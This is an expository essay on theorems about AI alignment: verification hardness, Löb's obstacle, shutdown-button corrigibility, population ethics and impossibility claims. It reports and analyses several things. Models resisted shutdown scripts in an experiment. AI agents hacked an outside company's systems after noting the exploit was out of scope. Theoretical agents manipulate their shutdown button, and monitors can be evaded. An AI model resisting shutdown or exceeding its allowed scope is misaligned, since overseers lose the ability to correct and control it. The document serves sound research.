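Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a guarantee covers only one fixed system, whereas an advanced AI might rewrite itself. Rice's theorem again implies that no program can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But developers can restrict which changes are allowed. For example, they could let a system rewrite everything except a final filter that deletes a forbidden output, so that it could keep changing without ever producing that output. Gumbau Mezquita rightly regards such restrictions as sacrifices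 of generality, but a developer may be willing to make them.

### How hard is it to check a neural network?

A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine everything an AI system on it might do. In practice there are too many possibilities to check one by one. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens. A useful checker therefore has to reason about many inputs at once.

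*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) cites the standard hardness result, which Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. They showed that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The voting problem that Bartholdi and colleagues hoped would deter manipulation is also NP-complete.

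A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about true-or-false variables. Each clause names three variables or their negations and holds if at least one of the three is true, and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause hold. Give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", add the term

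ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To discourage values in between, add for each variable the term

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. No term is ever negative, so the network's total output is 0 exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause. Proving that the output is always above 0 therefore means proving that the clauses have no solution.

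Deciding whether any input breaks a property is NP-complete. The opposite question, whether every input satisfies the property, is *coNP-complete*, and a fast method for answering either question would also answer the other.

Some transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which each attention step uses a single position in the text. The memory required can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Commercial models spread their attention over many positions, so the proof does not cover them directly.

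Undecidability and hardness results are worst-case results, and verification tools work on many real networks. Once a checker fixes which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. With n units there are up to 2^n combinations, but many never occur, and tools such as Marabou and α-β-CROWN can rule out many others in groups. According to Agarwal, complete verification is practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs.

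A faster method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each unit could take, one layer at a time. It covers infinitely many inputs in a single pass and never certifies a false claim, but its ranges can be too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the inputs into ten equal intervals narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1 but requires ten calculations.

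Agarwal tried this method on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of that region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64 per cent or more. This result mainly illustrates a weakness of interval bounds, though Agarwal presents it as confirming the theory. Each unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its minimum on that piece is at a corner, and a computer could check every corner almost instantly.

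Frontier models are too large for existing verification tools. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* says these tools can handle at most roughly a million neurons, and only in specialised cases. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 4.7 million comparable units and applies all of them to every token, so a 2,000-token prompt involves more than nine billion values. The tools also require the property being checked to be written as a formula. They can test whether small changes to an input alter a classifier's answer, but nobody has written a formula for "does not deceive its users".

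### Agarwal's and Yao's theorems about alignment

Agarwal assumes that this second problem has been solved and that someone has defined alignment precisely. The theorem then states that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- it never certifies a misaligned system
- it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all possible inputs
- its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size (*polynomial time*).

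A method for verifying an AI system can have any two of speed, reliability, and full coverage of inputs and aligned systems. Complete tools are slow, bounded checks leave out some inputs or fail to certify some aligned systems, and scoring models with a proxy reward is less reliable.

The proof assumes that alignment is a non-trivial behavioural property. For ReLU networks it also requires P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved in polynomial time. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem is enough. The first version of the paper counted modern transformers among these systems, citing proofs that allow unlimited numerical precision or unlimited text. The second version, which Agarwal retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, acknowledges that deployed language models are not among them.

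The first version also assumed that two networks with identical behaviour on every input could differ in how aligned they are, which contradicts the assumption that alignment is behavioural. The second version relies on two other barriers, the hardness result and the fact that a finite number of tests cannot establish what happens on every input. The latter limits only checkers that try inputs one at a time. A checker that reads the network's weights can cover infinitely many inputs together, as interval bound propagation does in Agarwal's own experiment.

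The hardness result still stands, and Agarwal sensibly concludes from it that anyone who calls a system safe should specify which of the three properties the evidence lacks, which inputs the guarantee covers, and what it excludes.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws a much stronger conclusion from a similar proof. Yao makes four assumptions:

- the system is flexible enough to compute any true-or-false formula with m variables
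- it counts as safe only if someone has proved that no input leads to catastrophe
- the risk of catastrophe never falls as the system's error rate rises
- society tolerates less risk as systems become more capable.

The hardness proof needs only the first two. Given any formula with m variables, one can build a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, and checking that is coNP-complete.

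Yao says that the result also holds when society accepts a small error rate, and that powerful systems will need a tolerance of one failure in a billion. But the proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), where 2^m is the number of possible inputs, because a formula that is not always true may fail on just one of them. One in a billion is below 2^(−m) only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. The proof therefore does not support Yao's claim that a tolerance of one in a billion is intractable for "any sufficiently complex system", because it does not cover that tolerance when m is above 29.

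For larger systems, random testing can distinguish a perfectly safe system from one that fails more than once in a billion inputs. About three billion tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence, if the tests resemble the inputs the system will meet. Yao replies that they may not, because a capable system with bad goals would search for the rare situations that testers missed. This is a good reason to worry about worst-case *inputs*, but the hardness proof is about worst-case *systems*, the ones hardest to check. Developers can avoid building those unless training produces a system that hides its intentions or someone deliberately makes a system hard to inspect.

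### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, one of the best-known conjectures behind hardness results turned out to be false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that there is some number c > 0 for which every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes its refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field. An algorithm from OpenAI solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time

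(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The notation O(…) hides constant factors. Dividing by √log n makes the exponent grow slightly more slowly than n, so for any positive c, the time falls below 2^(cn) once n is large enough. The same algorithm refutes SETH, the stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerned clauses with more variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October with no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

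The table sorts the results in this section by what they assume.

| Assumption | Results that need it |
|---|---|
| None | Rice's theorem; Alfonseca and colleagues on harm; Agarwal on systems that can run any program; Bergsträßer and colleagues on transformers |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Gumbau Mezquita on checking a fixed, finite system quickly |
| P ≠ NP | Katz and colleagues; Agarwal on ReLU networks; Yao on verification |
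| Cryptographic assumptions | Limits on filters for harmful requests; Yao on hidden backdoors |
| ETH (now refuted) | The claim that checking ReLU networks must take exponential time |

The result about transformers doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time solution. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, including all of NP, so P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP. The filter results show that no efficient filter can always separate harmful requests from harmless ones, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

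The named theorems all keep their support, but they are often taken to mean that the time to check a network must grow exponentially with its size, and that interpretation loses its support. Under ETH, the 3-SAT construction above would have implied exponential growth for the worst cases. P ≠ NP implies only that the time grows faster than any fixed power of n, as n^(log₂ n) does. For a network of 100 units, n^(log₂ n) is about 20 trillion steps, which a computer can manage, while 2^n is about 10^30, which is too many.

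The exponential claim may still be true. Fortnow stresses that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. He also stresses that the new algorithm does not improve on existing ones for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a general neural network into 3-SAT could also add too many.

P ≠ NP remains unproved, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the hundreds of AI-generated results OpenAI released in early October brought the question no closer to being settled. Bill Gasarch gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than narrower conjectures in the same blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which is that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The main evidence for a narrower conjecture, such as the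 one that limits how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, is that many people have tried and failed to refute it.

Experts can misjudge how secure such conjectures are. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in two strong assumptions, SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI systems refuted SETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture in a single month. As a result, a limit on how fast a computer can compare two strings of text lost its support, and a limit on finding approximate solutions to a network problem now depends only on P ≠ NP.

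The refutation changes nothing yet for anyone who wants to verify a real system. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the published bound is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Existing tools verify useful networks even though the general problem is NP-complete.

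## How have impossibility results shaped the theory of AI agents and their shutdown?

Verification becomes harder when an AI system can build its own successors, because the system has to do the checking itself. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, asked how an AI could be sure that a rewritten version of itself would still act safely. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Later theorists met similar obstacles when they tried to design agents that accept being switched off, and when they asked what objective an AI should have.

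### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will first have proved each action safe in T. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to prove in T, for every action, that

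if T proves "this action is safe", then this action is safe.

Let P be the sentence "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the theory T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only if it can already prove P. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if S is provable in T, then P".

1. If S is provable, T can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. S and that fact together give P, so P is provable too.
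2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. Combining this with the supposition, T proves "if S is provable, then P".
4. That sentence is S. T has therefore proved S, and P follows.

An agent that trusted its own proof system T in general could prove any action safe, however dangerous. A consistent agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

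Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial workarounds. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Another option is to limit which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

A logician can also drop one of the rules the proof uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three, including the rule that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. The standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like S. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

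The most influential response was to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities (recounted in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

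The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A statement priced at 70 cents pays a dollar if it is true. The prices must not allow any efficiently computable trader who risks a limited sum to make unlimited profits. Suppose the algorithm priced "the millionth digit of π is 7" at 30 cents, and kept doing the same for later and later digits. A trader could profit by betting against all these statements, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

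Such a reasoner comes to trust its future self. If all it knows is that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. This trust is compatible with Löb's theorem because it falls short of certainty. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and trusting a successor's beliefs is not enough to show that the successor will act well. Demski and colleagues have since sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties when they modify themselves.

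Outsiders doubted early on that this work would matter for real systems. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, recorded in October 2013, Holden Karnofsky said he had often agreed with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt that MIRI's strategy was bad, though he admitted he didn't really know what its staff were doing or why. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected more specifically that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes.

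The best argument for seeking proofs is that small risks add up. If a system rewrites itself a billion times and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about a thousand changes will go wrong. That may matter one day, but today's language models do not choose their actions by proving theorems, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. Work on the result led to a substantial theory of mathematical uncertainty by switching from proofs to probabilities, which most AI researchers were already using.

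### The shutdown button

A successor that keeps its predecessor's goal is dangerous if the goal was wrong. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They looked for a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, make sure any agents it builds also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

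The simplest design gives the agent its ordinary utility if no one presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent by giving up 1 unit of work. The table shows its expected utility.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
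|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent interferes with the button if the reward is too low or too high. In this example, it leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. That range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering, and it moves whenever the agent's prospects change.

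Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* keeps adjusting the reward so that it always equals what the agent would expect if the button stayed unpressed. The agent then won't give up any reward to influence the button, but it behaves badly in other ways. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that simply watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent then expects 10 after heads and receives 10 as compensation after tails, so it builds the arm. It also has no reason to make its machinery obey shutdown commands if doing so would reduce its work even slightly.

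These theorems rule out particular designs. Soares and colleagues showed that no known design met all their requirements, but they did not prove that the requirements conflict. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. Under six conditions, an agent that would rather stay on than be shut down will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that would rather be shut down will try to get it pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

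Another theorem shows that most useful agents will have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed if their preferences are *complete*. Completeness means that whenever an agent prefers neither of two options, it values them equally, so the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If its preferences are complete, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

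The remaining theorem concerns patience. An agent that would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow would also give up 50 today to avoid a shutdown that would prevent that discovery.

Thornley treats the theorems' conditions as a list of premises to try changing, which is how Dardashti recommends using no-go theorems in physics. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one condition, so Thornley asks which ones a useful agent could break, and whether breaking them would help. The obvious candidate, training agents to dislike tampering, may not work. There are many ways to tamper, including persuasion and making copies, and the agent might learn to avoid only those it met in training. A large enough opportunity might also outweigh its dislike. In the 2024 paper, Thornley found no condition that was clearly safe to drop.

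### Agents with incomplete preferences

A year later, Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposed dropping completeness. Its agents have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life up to shutdown. They have no preference between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference between them if it picks at random.

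People's preferences have gaps like this. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always choose mint chocolate chip over plain mint. No set of scores for the three flavours can represent that pattern.

Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short life, in which it earns 10, or a long one, in which it earns 20, and can pay 1 to guarantee a long life. An ordinary maximiser pays, because 19 is more than the average of 15. Thornley's agent doesn't pay, because it compares lives of the same length, and paying would leave it with 9 instead of 10 in a short life, or 19 instead of 20 in a long one.

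The main objection comes from *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that any agent that avoids needless losses must act as an expected utility maximiser. Suppose our ice cream eater has mint with chips, swaps it for pistachio, and then swaps that for plain mint. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the eater ends up with a worse flavour than the first one. Critics worry that a capable agent would notice this risk and fill the gaps in its preferences, and Thornley's earlier theorems would then apply again.

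Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers call this irrational, because the agent's preferences then depend on its past. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether such an agent is possible. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which is meant to support the same approach.

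Thornley is right that an agent can avoid exploitation without completing its preferences. Whether training produces agents that stick to plans that avoid exploitation is an empirical question. The proposed training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) found that the method worked for simple agents collecting coins on a grid.

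Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks on grids and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave the language models an unfamiliar test in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
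| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging for a setting unlike the training data, but the theory requires an agent that never pays, and Qwen still paid nearly a third of the time.

The grid agents scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on "usefulness" than agents trained normally. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this measure compares an agent's result only with the best possible result in a game of the same length. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. A normally trained agent presses it and collects both coins, but a grid agent presses it only about half the time. It therefore gives up the coins in the extra steps about half the time, however many there are. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

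### Do the shutdown theorems describe real agents?

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophic risk. They describe what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to defying that request, so Thornley's proof doesn't cover such an agent.

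That reply depends on the agent having roughly the right goals. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and unsure only whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because their objections would not change its view of what counts as success. Thorstad says that someone who expects a catastrophe has to argue that agents' goals will be this badly wrong, and that the theorems do not show this.

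Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offer a theorem meant to show that agents are likely to avoid shutdown. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the right behaviour in training. They then consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or move to states that it can keep revisiting. For any reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states gives an equally likely function that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. The more such states there are, the less likely shutdown becomes. Thorstad objects that trained systems do generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. The assumption closely resembles the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems,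 under which known cases provide no information about new ones.

Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned that a script was about to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once they had instructions for complying or an explanation of why they were being replaced. The models had been told to finish a task, so some of the resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction took priority.

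### Other designs for shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) accept an outcome that Thornley wanted to avoid. They propose building agents whose final goal is to be shut down, so that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do harm to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is not very serious, partly because an agent that could reach its own off switch would use it.

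*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps utility maximisation but splits the agent's utility into separate parts, ranked in strict priority. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch working rank above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh the reward for shutting down, and the two don't need to be delicately balanced.

Nayebi studies a game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) had shown that even an AI with exactly the same goals as a rational human may avoid shutdown in this game, since it may know something the human doesn't. Nayebi proves that the priority ordering makes the agent fully corrigible for a single round. Over many rounds, and with agents that create other agents, the probability of a safety violation stays bounded if the agent has learned each part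 of its utility accurately and plans nearly optimally.

The first of those conditions is hard to meet. Nayebi acknowledges that developers still have to train accurate proxies for values such as deference, which brings back the problem of imperfect rewards. Strict priorities can also be wasteful. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use valuable resources to check it repeatedly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines strict priorities with incomplete preferences and uncertainty about what people want.

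### Population ethics and uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019) reached a similar recommendation in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drawing on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The earliest impossibility result in that field is the mere addition paradox. The table shows a version of it in which a life barely worth living scores just above 0.

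| World | People | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| B | The same 1,000 at 101, and 99,000 others at 1 | 200,000 |
| C | 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 |

Population B seems better than population A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same number of people have more welfare in total, and they share it equally. Yet A seems better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. These judgements form a cycle, like the majority preferences in Condorcet's example.

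The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved stronger theorems from weaker premises. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes one of them, which shows that no ranking of populations meets five conditions. Roughly, they are:

- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- *General non-extreme priority*: a slight gain for one person does not justify reducing a large number of others from excellent lives to barely good ones.
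- *Non-elitism*: a slight loss for one well-off person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to nearly the same level.
- *Weak non-sadism*: there is some number of bad lives that it is never better to add than any number of good ones.
- *Weak quality addition*: adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

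Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not have a single, fixed objective function, because any such function violates a principle that people hold strongly. The AI could instead leave some outcomes unranked, or spread its confidence over several rankings. In the second case, the impossibility theorem sets a minimum on the AI's uncertainty. Any consistent ranking of A, B and C breaks at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1. The AI must therefore give at least one judgement a probability of no more than two thirds.

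One reply is to give up a judgement. Total utilitarians, who rank worlds by their total welfare, accept that C is best, and the theorem gives no reason to think them wrong. Another reply, proposed by the philosopher Ralf Bader, is to leave all populations of different sizes unranked against each other. This breaks the cycle, but it also implies that adding a million people in agony makes a world no worse. Thornley notes that POST similarly leaves lives of different lengths unranked.

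A system that is uncertain about the rankings can't avoid the choice either if it must act alone. If it scores each world under every ranking and averages the scores by probability, it ends up with a single ranking again, which violates one of the judgements. Uncertainty helps more if it leads the system to consult people before making such a choice.

Arrhenius's theorem also applies only to a system that has to rank every possible population. Software that helps doctors choose treatments rarely affects how many people will ever exist. A system that advised governments on climate or population policy might have to compare possible populations, but governments have to do this too, and the theorem also applies to their rankings.

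## Can a theorem show that alignment as a whole is impossible?

Eckersley used a theorem about populations to argue against giving AI a fixed objective. Others go further and argue from particular theorems that nobody can reliably align advanced AI. A theorem would prove this only if it showed that every AI system useful enough to build is misaligned. The sound theorems show less, for instance that no single method works for every system or that two goals conflict. One paper claims the full conclusion, but its mathematics is wrong at several steps.

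### A list of limits and the claim of uncontrollability

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results, including Arrow's theorem, the no-free-lunch theorems and Löb's theorem. It marks which ones have proofs. Several do not, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

Yampolskiy makes the most ambitious impossibility claim, that humanity cannot both benefit from an intelligence superior to its own and stay safely in control of it. The proof relies on a paradox of self-reference. Suppose an AI must carry out every order literally, and someone orders it to disobey that very order. Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa, so perfect control of this kind is impossible.

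The survey, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, says that the proof works only in "degenerate conditions" and applies equally to humans, including a person's control over themselves. Human employees could not follow that order either, but employers manage them well enough. The proof also covers only *explicit* control, in which the system takes orders literally. The survey describes three other kinds, in which the system applies common sense, works out what the person meant, or decides what is best for the person. It leaves open whether these are possible.

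In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI completely safe, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Their first reason for ruling out proof, the limits of logic, is weak, because people can still prove that particular programs are safe. Their second reason is better. Any proof about a machine in the world relies on a description of the world, which may be wrong. Relying on probabilistic guarantees instead means deciding how much safety is enough, a question Brcic and Yampolskiy raise but don't answer.

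### Großmann's three claims

In November 2026, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence published a broader argument, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. It opposes the idea that researchers could solve alignment once and for all, after which AI development could safely go ahead. Großmann makes three claims:

- Alignment is not well defined, because human values conflict and change, and AI may itself change them.
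- Even with a definite target, nobody can generally guarantee that a system will meet it.
- Even systems that meet their targets can harm society through their effects on each other and on institutions.

The first claim draws partly on results about combining preferences, such as Ge and colleagues' theorem. Großmann also warns against judging alignment by hindsight. If an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, and transformers later did great harm, a standard based on outcomes would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. This is a good reason to state the target in advance, but an incomplete target can still settle many cases. For example, nobody needs a full theory of human values to call the AI agents in Großmann's opening example misaligned. In that incident, the agents hacked an outside company's systems, and one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and carried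 on.

Großmann supports the third claim with examples rather than theorems. If a police force sends more officers to an area, the officers observe more crime there, and software that learns from their observations may send still more officers. Großmann also cites simulations in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. If the claim is right, alignment is not enough for safety, but it may still be possible and necessary.

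Only the second claim depends heavily on impossibility theorems. Großmann cites undecidability, the hardness results of Agarwal and Yao, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem on proxy rewards, and adds that monitoring cannot make up for these limits because monitors miss some harmful behaviour and capable systems can evade them. But Großmann concedes that the verification theorems are worst-case results, so they do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann also accepts that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. "Not solvable" therefore means that no general guarantee is available for open-ended use.

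Großmann replies that a guarantee must cover the worst cases. As with Yao's hardness proof, that holds for inputs but not for systems, since developers choose which system to build. One proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a program that verifies the system against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee would be only as good as the world model and the specification. This is a serious practical difficulty, but no theorem shows that it cannot be overcome.

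### Rare failures at scale

Großmann's best argument is that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because even very rare failures add up. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then N uses produce pN failures on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

Suppose people use a system a billion times a day, or 365 billion times a year.

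| Failure rate | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 365,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 365 | almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.365 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00365 | 0.4% |

To keep the yearly chance of any failure below 1 per cent, the failure rate must be below about 1 in 36 trillion. Ordinary testing could not confirm such a rate, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 110 trillion tests without a failure, equivalent to about 300 years of use.

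How much this matters depends on the harm a failure causes. 365 rude replies a year would be an excellent record, but even one failure that helps someone start a pandemic would be unacceptable. The argument is therefore strongest for irreversible harms.

Großmann gives two reasons why the simple calculation may be too optimistic. First, failures can spread, for example if a system copies itself. If each failure causes k more on average, and k is below 1, then one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − k) failures in total, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the calculation sets no limit on the total. Second, competition may favour systems that persist or perform well even if they are less aligned, so p could rise over time. Deliberate attacks are a further problem, because someone who finds a one-in-a-billion prompt that works can send it repeatedly.

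Developers can forecast some rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let the researchers forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. If that ratio held at any scale, 365 million test queries could forecast a year of use in the example above. But the method cannot anticipate attacks or uses unlike those in the tests.

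The argument from scale shows how low a failure rate has to be, but not that such a rate cannot be achieved, so it is not an impossibility theorem. It still supports Großmann's advice to keep monitoring systems after release and to make institutions better able to withstand failures, without waiting for a complete solution.

### Does the power to approximate anything make networks unsafe?

Unlike Großmann, who allows for restricted systems, Yao (2025) argues in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that there are "no escape routes". The argument starts from the universal approximation theorem, which shows that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. It has three steps.

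1. Almost every smooth function is full of "catastrophic" points, where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output.
2. Large enough networks can approximate all these functions.
3. Any network that is useful for real tasks is therefore full of catastrophic failures.

Yao infers that whole research programmes must fail, including interpretability, automated verification, and AI-assisted alignment research, because each would need a universal approximator.

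The third step does not follow from the second. A family of networks that can represent dangerous functions can also represent safe ones. A trained network is only one member of that family, and it need not be a dangerous one.

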